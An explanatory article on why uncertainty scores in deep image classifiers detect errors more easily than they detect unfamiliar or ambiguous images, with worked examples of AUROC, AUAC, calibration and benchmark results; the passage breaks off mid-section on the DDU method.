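# Why specialised uncertainty tasks are harder than predictive ones in deep image classifiers

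## Uncertainty scores and the questions they are asked

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which learn from example pictures with known labels. ImageNet, a collection used in much of the research, has about 1.2 million such pictures in 1,000 classes. A classifier can also give each image an uncertainty score, a number that is higher when its answer is less certain. Operators can then accept the answers with low scores and pass the rest to a person.

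*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods of computing an uncertainty score under the same conditions. Nearly all of them did well, and about equally well, at ranking a classifier's wrong answers as more uncertain than its right ones. They did less well at the two more specialised tasks of picking out images unlike the training data and matching how much people disagree about an image.

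The finding matters for deciding when to trust a model, because success on the easier test is weak evidence of success on the other two. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that gives confident answers when it should flag difficult cases for a person. A hospital could check for this on scans from its own archive, find that the uncertainty score catches most of the errors, and start using the model. It would still know little about how the score behaves on scans from a new machine. It also would not know whether a high score means that the scan is unreadable and should be retaken, or that the model has seen too few similar cases and a specialist should look.

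### From class probabilities to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for penguin, seal and beaver. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, here penguin.

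Two simple formulas each reduce the list of probabilities to a single score. The first is one minus the top probability, which is 0.33 in the example. The second is the entropy, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which uses every probability in the list. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms, it is 0.83 in the example, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Predictions with the same top probability can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three animals give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

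Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline for more elaborate methods to beat, and benchmarks still include a similar one. This baseline is an ordinary classifier whose uncertainty score comes from its own softmax output. It is trained with cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the right class.

It is risky to read softmax probabilities as betting odds. The exponential grows fast, so a modest change in one logit changes the probabilities a lot. If the penguin logit in the example rises from 2 to 3, the probability of penguin rises from 0.67 to 0.84. The formula does not ensure that predictions with a probability of 0.84 are right 84% of the time.

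### Three questions, three kinds of uncertainty

People most often use uncertainty scores to detect wrong predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce an ImageNet photograph that the network EfficientNet wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83 per cent. If the score is one minus the top probability, this prediction scores 0.17, so a user who reviewed only predictions scoring above, say, 0.3 would have missed the error.

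A user may also want to know whether an image is unlike the training data. If a classifier trained only on handwritten digits is given a photograph of a dog, none of its possible answers is right, but softmax still divides the whole probability among the ten digits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel ran this kind of test with shrunken black-and-white versions of everyday photographs, the top probability averaged 87 per cent. With random noise, it averaged 91 per cent.

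People would also disagree about what some pictures show. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, shows an ImageNet photograph of a penguin that could as well be a seal, or perhaps a beaver. The picture does not contain enough information to identify the animal, so neither a better network nor a human expert could be certain which it is.

The last two cases correspond to two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Even the best model of a coin can give only probabilities for heads and tails. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and in image classification it lies in the image itself, as with the doubtful penguin. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned,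 as when a digit classifier is given an image of a dog.

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the label from all sources combined, and a score for it is tested on how well it predicts the classifier's errors. A misclassified picture of a keyboard counts the same in this test whether the picture was poor or it was ordinary but the network had learned keyboards badly.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty further. Some arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relation between images and labels, and some because limited data do not identify the best model of that type. They also note that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. A second, closer photograph of the penguin might remove all doubt about the animal, but the doubt about the original photograph would remain. Usage varies, as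 the review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, but most of the literature connects "aleatoric" with randomness and "epistemic" with the state of knowledge.

If a system must answer every time, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, and some statisticians argue for this reason that a single probability is enough. But many systems can decline to answer, or their developers can collect labels for the images on which more training would help most. Labelling hopelessly ambiguous images would waste money, so the developers need a score that rises with missing knowledge but stays low when an image is merely ambiguous.

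Researchers need a ground truth to test an uncertainty score against, and this is much easier to get for some kinds of uncertainty than for others. For predictive uncertainty, the label is enough, since it shows whether the prediction was right. For aleatoric uncertainty, researchers ask several people to label the same image and turn their votes into a soft label, which is a distribution over classes. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the entropy of the soft label as the image's true ambiguity. People often disagree about an image's class. Kirchhof cites a 2020 study by Lucas Beyer and others in which they did so for 29.9 per cent of the ImageNet images.

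Epistemic uncertainty has no comparable reference to test scores against. In principle, one could train a separate network on each of many fresh training sets from the same source and measure how much the predictions for an image vary. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this impossible in practice or too noisy to be useful. Like most of the field, they instead use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of distinguishing images that resemble the training data from images that don't. In *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasoning that an input from a source the model has never seen is the standard case of ignorance, so its epistemic uncertainty score should be higher.

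However, OOD detection is only a proxy for testing whether a score reflects what the network has learned. A network may have learned too little about a rare class whose images look ordinary, and an OOD test does not reward a high score on them. The test also penalises a low score on an image in an unfamiliar style, even if the network classifies the object easily and the low score is appropriate.

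### Deep ensembles and second-order distributions

A single network gives one list of class probabilities, and a list split evenly between penguin and seal could reflect either an ambiguous picture or poor learning. One way to get more information is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default. All five train on the same full training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the data, which the researchers found to be enough variety in practice. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the five lists of probabilities. Training the ensemble and running it on an image each take five times as much computation as with a single network.

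The separate lists hold information that the average loses. Take two photographs and a choice between penguin and seal:

- For one photograph, all five networks give penguin a probability of 0.5.
- For the other, they give it 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

The average prediction is 0.5 for both photographs, so any score computed from the average alone is the same for both. The variance among the individual networks is 0 for one photograph and 0.10 for the other. The uncertainty in the zero-variance case looks like aleatoric uncertainty, because five separately trained networks all predict 0.5. The scattered predictions look more like epistemic uncertainty, because the data evidently did not determine what a network should predict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at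 20 per cent from very little data.

The five lists are a small sample from a second-order distribution. An ordinary softmax output is a distribution over classes, and a second-order distribution is a distribution over possible softmax outputs. A deep ensemble is the simplest example. Other methods produce a second-order distribution from one network, for instance by switching off random parts of it on repeated runs. An aggregator is a formula that reduces a second-order distribution to one uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the average softmax output or the variance among the members. A widely used formula splits the entropy of the average into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

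### Two ways of marking a score

An error detector can flag every image whose uncertainty score is above a chosen cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why the detector's accuracy is a misleading measure of its quality when errors are rare. Their digit classifier got 1.7 per cent of its test images wrong, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been correct for the other 98.3 per cent. The choice of cut-off also depends on how each user weighs missed errors against false alarms.

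AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both difficulties. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. In error detection the positives are the wrong predictions, and in OOD detection they are the unfamiliar images. A score no better than guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, a softmax score can be useful even where its values are far too confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified and familiar ones.

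Six invented images are enough to show the calculation. Ten annotators have labelled each image, and their votes fall on two classes at most.

| Image | Uncertainty score | Prediction | Votes | Rank by score | Rank by ambiguity | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | right | 9–1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.12 | right | 7–3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.17 | wrong | 10–0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.30 | right | 5–5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
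| E | 0.45 | right | 8–2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 0.62 | wrong | 6–4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Two predictions are wrong and four are right, which makes eight pairs of a wrong and a right one. Image F has a higher score than all four images with right predictions and wins four pairs. Image C has a higher score than A and B but a lower one than D and E, and wins two. Six wins out of eight give an AUROC of 0.75. (A tie would count as half a win.)

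AUROC needs two groups, and ambiguity comes in degrees. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which expresses how far two quantities put the same images in the same order. It runs from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. To compute it, one ranks the images by uncertainty score and again by ambiguity, here from the unanimous vote on image C to the even split on image D. One then takes the difference d between the two ranks of each image. When there are no ties, the correlation for n images is

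ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 18, and n is 6, so ρ = 1 − 108/210, or 0.49. Image C lowers both results. The classifier misclassified it with a low score, and all ten annotators agreed on the label, so ambiguity in the picture cannot explain the error.

The score's results of 0.75 on errors and 0.49 on ambiguity can't be compared directly, because guessing gives 0.5 on the AUROC scale and 0 on the other. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1 on both scales. This turns 0.75 into 0.50, almost the same as 0.49, though the conversion is rough because the two measures count different things.

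## Testing whether a score picks out wrong predictions

A score for predictive uncertainty should predict a classifier's errors, and researchers test this in three ways. In correctness prediction, they check whether wrong predictions get higher scores than right ones. In abstained prediction, they set aside the most uncertain images and measure the classifier's accuracy on the rest. For calibration, they compare the classifier's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. All three tests use the same images and labels, but a method can do well on one and poorly on another.

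### Correctness prediction

Researchers measure correctness prediction by the AUROC, which they compute as in the six-image example above.

For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on the dataset, and trained it for another 50 passes through the data with each method. The baseline then classified 78.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The researchers ran eighteen of the nineteen methods on ImageNet, as the other had memory and stability problems at that scale. Where a method produced a second-order distribution, they tried up to fourteen aggregators and reported the best. They also chose each method's training settings by its AUROC on this task.

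Most methods came within 0.014 of the baseline's AUROC, meaning that they put at most 1.4 more or fewer pairs per hundred in the right order than the baseline did. Newer methods had no clear advantage over older ones. HET-XL, a 2023 method in which the network estimates how noisy its own internal features are for each image, did not outperform the deep ensemble or MC Dropout, a 2016 method that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

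Training a network for the task itself did not help much either. Two of the methods add an output to the classifier, one to estimate the chance that the prediction is right and the other to estimate the training loss. Mucsányi and colleagues single out neither as clearly better than the baseline. They single out two other methods, the "evidential" methods EDL and PostNet, but these had lower accuracy, which matters in abstained prediction.

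The Mahalanobis method failed at this task. It models the training images of each class as a cloud of points in the network's internal features, and scores an image based on its distance to the nearest cloud. A photograph that could be a penguin or a seal may lie close to both clouds and so get a low score, although the classifier could easily be wrong about it.

The researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, with each photograph measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Most methods came within 0.02 of the baseline, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.95. The order of the methods changed considerably between the datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.515. Since most methods are so close together, a small lead on one dataset is a poor reason to choose a method for another.

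### Abstained prediction

A user who can pass some images to a person needs to know how accurate the classifier is on the rest. Coverage is the share of images left to the classifier. To draw the accuracy-coverage curve, researchers rank the images from lowest to highest uncertainty score, then compute the accuracy on the first image, on the first two, and so on up to the full set. The area under this curve (AUAC) is the average of these accuracies.

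In the six-image example, the predictions in order of score are right, right, wrong, right, right and wrong. The accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.67, and their average, the AUAC, is 0.81. If both wrong predictions came last, the accuracies would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.67, and the AUAC would be 0.91. Both sequences end at 0.67 because a better score changes the order of the predictions without correcting any of them.

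On ImageNet, every method except Mahalanobis had an AUAC above 0.91. Most scored within 0.03 of each other, and only a few beat the baseline. On CIFAR-10, every method except Mahalanobis exceeded 0.99, so a user could get almost perfect accuracy by declining to classify a very small share of the images. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the task as saturated, which they say agrees with the findings of Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, who studied 523 ImageNet classifiers in 2023. The two studies complement each other because the earlier one compared architectures, while the benchmark compared methods on a fixed architecture.

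The *probly* benchmark of 2026 offers a partly independent check. Hofman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but wrote their own software, trained for 20 passes and included several newer methods. They call abstained prediction "selective prediction" and measure it in the same way. These are some of their results, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Main difference from the baseline | AUAC, ImageNet | AUAC, CIFAR-10 |
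|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Averages ten networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| DDU | Adds a model of where each class lies in the network's features | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| Baseline | – | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| MC Dropout | Switches off random parts on repeated runs | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all logits by one constant | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| EDL | Outputs amounts of evidence for each class | 0.907 | 0.987 |
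| SNGP | Replaces the last layer with one that responds to distance from the training data | 0.892 | 0.991 |
| PostNet | Derives evidence from similar training images | 0.879 | 0.989 |

Hofman and colleagues call the baseline "highly competitive". Of the 23 other methods they ran on ImageNet, six scored higher than the baseline, two matched it to three decimals and fifteen scored lower. The deep ensemble had the largest lead, at 0.008. Ensemble-based methods took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with about three for a single network. Averaging networks often improves the predictions, which also raises AUAC, so the lead does not show that the ensemble's scores are better at picking out errors.

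How large a gain looks depends on whether it is expressed in absolute or relative terms. On ImageNet, the ensemble reduces the average error rate along the curve from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent, or by about a ninth. On CIFAR-10, it raises AUAC by only 0.004, but this cuts the average error rate by more than half, from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent.

The scores in *probly* are also more spread out than those of 2024, and the lowest on ImageNet is 0.860. The choice of aggregator is probably part of the reason. Mucsányi and colleagues reported each method with its best aggregator, while Hofman and colleagues used the measure from the paper that introduced the method. When Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with other measures for some of the methods, they found the measures nearly interchangeable for abstained prediction. There are exceptions, such as the sub-ensemble, whose members share part of the network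 to save compute. Replacing the entropy with one minus the top probability raised its AUAC on ImageNet from 0.902 to 0.925, almost the baseline's level. This change is larger than the deep ensemble's lead over the baseline.

### Why evidential methods win one test and lose the other

An evidential network outputs a positive number αₖ representing the evidence for each class k. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard second-order distribution. The network's predicted probability for class k is its share of the total, αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ. For K classes, the "vacuity" K / Σⱼ αⱼ measures how little evidence there is overall.

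If a network assigns evidence of 9, 2 and 1 to penguin, seal and beaver, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, and the vacuity is 3/12, or 0.25. Evidence of 90, 20 and 10 gives the same probabilities but a vacuity of only 0.025. A single network can therefore distinguish a prediction based on much evidence from the same prediction based on little.

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains the network to output this evidence directly and penalises unsupported evidence. PostNet (posterior network) estimates how many training images of each class resemble the new image and adds one to each count, so an image unlike any training image gets nearly equal evidence for every class.

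On ImageNet, EDL and PostNet had considerably better AUROCs for correctness than the other methods, but their AUACs were no better because they classified fewer images correctly. The six-image example shows how making more mistakes can raise a classifier's AUROC while lowering its AUAC. If the classifier also got image E wrong and all the scores stayed the same, the new error would be easy to detect because E has the second-highest score.

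| | Accuracy | AUROC | AUAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on C and F | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Wrong on C, E and F | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The AUROC rises because the wrong prediction now has the higher uncertainty in eight of nine wrong-right pairs, up from six of eight. The AUAC falls because fewer predictions are right. A user would prefer the original classifier, which is at least as accurate at every coverage.

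The example does not prove that the evidential methods gained their lead in this way, but another result from Mucsányi and colleagues supports this explanation. When they required similar classification accuracy from all methods, the evidential ones lost their advantage. The *probly* results are also consistent with it, since both methods score below the baseline in AUAC on both datasets. PostNet's accuracy may be lower partly because it compresses each image into a short list of features to estimate how common similar images are. In *probly*, this list has only 16 numbers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

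An AUROC for correctness is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy. It is a fair way to compare uncertainty scores when they all apply to the same set of predictions. When each method also changes the predictions, the scores are tested on different sets of errors, and some sets are easier to detect than others.

### Why the simple score is hard to beat

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) study abstained prediction with different losses in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They argue that the uncertainty score should match the loss the user cares about. If the user simply counts errors, the best score ranks predictions by their chance of being wrong, which makes the baseline's success less surprising.

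Ranking images from the lowest chance of error to the highest minimises the expected number of errors at every coverage. Suppose a ranking instead puts an image with a 30 per cent chance of error just before one with a 10 per cent chance. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2 at the coverage that includes only one of them, and changes nothing at any other coverage. Repeating such swaps improves the ranking until all the images are in order.

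If a classifier's probabilities were correct, its chance of error on an image would be one minus the top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline. A more elaborate method can improve on it only by producing better predictions or by finding information about errors that the top probability doesn't contain.

The lower-ranked classes evidently carry some information about errors, because the probabilities of real networks are not exactly right. In the *probly* test, Hofman and colleagues ran eight methods on ImageNet with three aggregators each. One minus the top probability, which matches the way errors are counted, was the best aggregator for only three of the eight methods. For a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, the average error rate along the curve was 8.0 per cent with this aggregator and 7.0 per cent with the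 entropy. The deep ensemble's error rate varied less across aggregators, between 6.5 and 6.8 per cent.

### Calibration

AUROC and AUAC depend only on the order of the scores. A user who has to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking a specialist also needs the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that the classifier's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence.

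The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by their top probability. In each bin they take the gap between the average top probability and the accuracy, and then they average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the accuracy in the bin, and confₘ is its average top probability. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average top probability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average top probability of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

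A good ECE is weak evidence that a classifier's confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A classifier with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent that assigned a confidence of 0.785 to every image would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead assigned 0.99 to each right prediction and 0.98 to each wrong one, its AUROC would be perfect, but its ECE, computed with a single bin, would be about 0.20.

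Temperature scaling improves calibration with a single number. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for penguin, seal and beaver, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of penguin from 0.67 to 0.51. Penguin remains the prediction at any temperature, so accuracy does not change. Mucsányi and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10.1 and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images.

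On ImageNet, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation had far lower calibration errors than the baseline, but their AUROCs for correctness were no better. The Laplace approximation estimates how much a trained network's last-layer weights could vary while still fitting the data. Both methods use held-out images to adjust their probabilities, which gives them an advantage on calibration error.

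Temperature scaling hardly improves the ranking because it applies the same adjustment to every image. If all predictions are too confident, it can lower them all, but it has no information about which ones are wrong. With two classes, it cannot change the order of the images at all. With three or more it can, as these two images show:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
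|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −8 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes which image is more uncertain, from the one with a single strong rival class to the one with two weaker rivals.

Such reordering may explain why temperature scaling lowered the AUAC on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914 in *probly*. Temperature scaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so lower accuracy cannot be the cause if the network and test images are the same. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 1,000, the AUAC rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994. The claim that temperature scaling preserves the ranking is therefore a good approximation in the 2024 benchmark, but it does not always hold.

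Mucsányi and colleagues also used a measure that depends on both ranking and calibration. It treats the uncertainty score as the probability that the prediction is wrong and applies a logarithmic penalty based on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Most methods beat the baseline on this measure on ImageNet. EDL did best there, and the deep ensemble did best on CIFAR-10. The methods therefore differ more than their AUROCs suggest, and much of the difference is in calibration.

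ECE is an average over many images, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. When several annotators label each image, researchers can check the predicted probabilities image by image. Hofman and colleagues did this for microscope images of mouse bone, which annotators had sorted into three classes, with about 15 votes per image on average. They trained their networks on four of the dataset's five parts and compared predictions with votes on the fifth. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move between classes for the prediction to match the distribution of votes. For the average prediction of a ten-network ensemble, this distance was 0.22. Fifteen votes give only a rough estimate of the true distribution, so part of the distance is due to sampling noise.

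### A plateau below the ceiling

"Saturated" can mean that the methods score alike or that they have almost reached the best possible score. The ImageNet results clearly show that the methods score alike. To judge whether they are close to the best possible score, we need the limits on AUAC for a given accuracy, which are easy to calculate. The calculation here is not part of either benchmark.

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on all images. If the uncertainty score ranks them at random, the expected accuracy is a at every coverage, so the AUAC is a. With a perfect ranking, all right predictions come before all wrong ones. The accuracy is then 1 up to a coverage of a. At any higher coverage c it is a/c, because the classifier has already used all its right answers. The area under this curve is

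a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a)

At the ImageNet baseline's accuracy of 0.785, a random ranking gives an AUAC of 0.785 and a perfect one gives 0.975. An AUAC of 0.91 is 0.125 above random, which is about 66 per cent of the possible gain of 0.190. Even an AUAC of 0.94 would achieve only 82 per cent of it. These percentages are approximate because each method has its own accuracy. The ImageNet scores therefore plateau well below the score of a perfect ranking.

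The same formula shows how strongly accuracy affects the measure:

| Accuracy | AUAC, random ranking | AUAC, perfect ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.906 | 0.306 |
| 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.975 | 0.190 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.049 |

A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy gets an AUAC of 0.95 even if its uncertainty score is useless. This is higher than a classifier with 60 per cent accuracy could get with a perfect score. An AUAC above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 is therefore much weaker evidence of a good score than it seems, and Mucsányi and colleagues attribute it largely to the high accuracy on that dataset. Even Mahalanobis, which is poor at detecting errors, comes close to 1 there.

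They also report rAULC and E-AURC, two measures that adjust AUAC for accuracy in different ways and rank the methods quite differently. Across the methods, rAULC has a correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC for correctness, while E-AURC mostly follows the unadjusted AUAC. A claim that one method is better at abstaining can therefore depend on which adjustment the researcher chose.

The perfect ranking is also an unrealistic target. If a photograph could equally be a penguin or a seal, no score can reveal which name the annotator chose. Suppose that 57 per cent of the images were clear and that each of the rest was equally likely to have either of two labels. The best classifier would have an accuracy of 0.785, as on ImageNet. The best possible score would identify every ambiguous image, but its AUAC would still be only about 0.945. An AUAC of 0.91 would then be 78 per cent of the way from random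 to the true ceiling. Nobody knows what share of the ImageNet errors is unavoidable in this sense, so the exact ceiling is unknown, but it is below 0.975, and the 66 per cent therefore understates how close the methods are to it.

Faulty labels also lower the highest score a method can reach, and AUAC is especially sensitive to them. An error near the start of the ranking counts in almost every average along the curve, while one near the end counts in only a few. For a large test set, the weight of an error is −ln q, where q is its position as a share of the ranking. An error 1 per cent of the way through has a weight of 4.6 and one at 90 per cent has a weight of 0.11, so the earlier error lowers the score about 44 times as much. Some of these confident errors will be correct predictions marked wrong because the label is faulty. Every good method will be confident about such images and lose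 the same amount for them, which makes the methods look more alike.

AUAC also averages over coverages that a user may never choose. A hospital that can send a fifth of its scans to a specialist needs to know the accuracy at 80 per cent coverage. For a classifier with an overall accuracy of 0.785, this could range from 0.785 with a random ranking to 0.98 with a perfect one. Two methods with the same AUAC can differ at that coverage, so users should compare methods at the coverage they plan to use.

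There is also some evidence that errors can be detected better in other kinds of classifier. CLIP and SigLIP are vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. They classify an image by measuring how well it matches a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a penguin". Softmax can turn these similarities into probabilities, but the models often match an image strongly with the wrong text. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a score that also compares the image with training images. The researchers compressed the model's image features to 128 numbers and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the training images of each class. Their score combines the top softmax probability with how well the new image fits the predicted class compared with the other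 classes.

They report AUROCs for error detection 4 to 23 per cent higher than the next best method's on five datasets, including ImageNet. Like Mahalanobis, their method models each class as a cloud of points. But Mahalanobis measures only the distance to the nearest cloud, while their method compares the predicted class with competing classes, which is more relevant to whether the prediction is right.

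The gain is consistent with the plateau among ordinary classifiers. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text and need no labelled training set for the classes they are tested on, so labelled examples can give the score information that the classifier lacked. As few as ten images per class were enough for state-of-the-art results. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has already learned its classes from such examples, so modelling them again may add much less. On the vision-language models, too, several more elaborate methods often did worse than the top softmax probability.

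## Testing whether a score picks out unfamiliar images

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers mix images that resemble the training data with images from elsewhere, usually in equal numbers. They compute an uncertainty score for each image, then calculate the AUROC with the unfamiliar images as the positives. They don't need class labels for this test, only a record of which set each image came from.

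Hofman and colleagues reduce the larger set to the size of the smaller one and resize all the images in the same way, so that differences in format do not reveal which set an image came from. Most methods use no unfamiliar images in training, so their scores have to rise on kinds of images that played no part in their design.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An unfamiliar image may show a known class in poor condition, a new class that resembles a known one, or something quite different. These are common test sets for ImageNet classifiers:

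| Test set | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, at five levels of severity | Corrupted |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images of classes outside the 1,000, chosen because they are easy to confuse with them | Near |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 categories, each inspected to make sure that it shows no ImageNet class | Near |
| iNaturalist | Photographs of wild species from a citizen science platform | Far |
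| Textures | Pictures of surfaces in 47 categories, with almost nothing else in view | Far |

How closely OOD detection resembles error detection depends on the kind of test set. A classifier may well still label a corrupted photograph of a penguin correctly, but any label it can give an image of a new class is wrong.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a score that is 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every right one, which makes it perfect at correctness prediction. Let the classifier's accuracy be a on the familiar images and b on the unfamiliar ones. The score ranks a pair correctly if the classifier misclassifies only the unfamiliar image, and incorrectly if it misclassifies only the familiar one. All other pairs are ties. Its AUROC for OOD detection is then

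½ + ½(a − b)

With new classes, b is 0, and at the ImageNet baseline's accuracy of 0.785 a flawless error detector has an AUROC of 0.89 on the OOD test. With ImageNet-C at severity two, which lowers accuracy by 27 per cent, its AUROC is only 0.61, or 0.64 if the 27 per cent means percentage points. It does badly there because the classifier still gets more than half of the corrupted images right, and the detector gives those images low scores.

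### The test with corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues used all the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity two as their unfamiliar images. The methods differed much more in performance than they had on correctness prediction. Mahalanobis, which had failed to detect errors, came first. DDU, which also measures how far an image lies from the training data, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

Only Mahalanobis had the advantage of being trained on the same type and strength of image corruption used in the test. It includes a small classifier trained on a mixture of familiar images and unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-C at severity two. The test images themselves were not used in this training.

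The researchers repeated the test at other severities. Every method improved as the damage became stronger, but Mahalanobis improved less than the others. At severity three, the deep ensemble and the shallow ensemble (a single network with several output layers) overtook it. At severities four and five, it fell below the baseline. Stronger blur and noise should be easier to detect, so a general detector of unfamiliar images would not fall behind an ordinary classifier as severity increased. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis had adapted to severity two and could not generalise as well as the other methods.

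On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis also led by a wide margin at severity two, but the other methods ranked differently. Across all methods and aggregators, the OOD rankings on the two datasets had a rank correlation of only 0.37, lower than for correctness prediction. A good result on small images is therefore even weaker evidence of a good result on large ones for OOD detection than for correctness prediction.

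The other methods might have detected corruption better with different training settings, because the researchers chose the settings for correctness prediction. On ImageNet, the AUROC for OOD detection was the only measure that did not correlate with the others across methods, so settings that improve correctness prediction need not improve OOD detection. The choice of aggregator also matters. Aggregators that measure disagreement were often not the best in this benchmark, although Hofman and colleagues found in 2025 that mutual information, a measure of disagreement, worked best for OOD detection.

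### How Mahalanobis and DDU measure distance

Features are the numbers that a layer of the network computes from an image. Like Mahalanobis, DDU gives a high score to an image whose features lie far from the clusters formed by the features of each class's training images.

Plain distance would be misleading, because some features vary a lot within a class and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For an image x and a class c, its square is

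D² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An image 1 away from the class average on the first feature has a D² of 1, while an image only 0.5 away on the second has a D² of 25 and is scored as far more unusual.

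The Mahalanobis method works in four steps:

1. At each of several layers, it finds the class with the smallest D².
2. It changes the image's pixels very slightly in the direction that brings the features closer to that class. This is meant to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.
3. It measures the distance again at each layer.
4. It adds up the distances with weights learned from a set of known familiar and unfamiliar images.

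DDU, short for deep deterministic uncertainty, uses only the last features before the logits. It places a bell-shaped distribution over each class and computes how probable the image's features are under all of them together:

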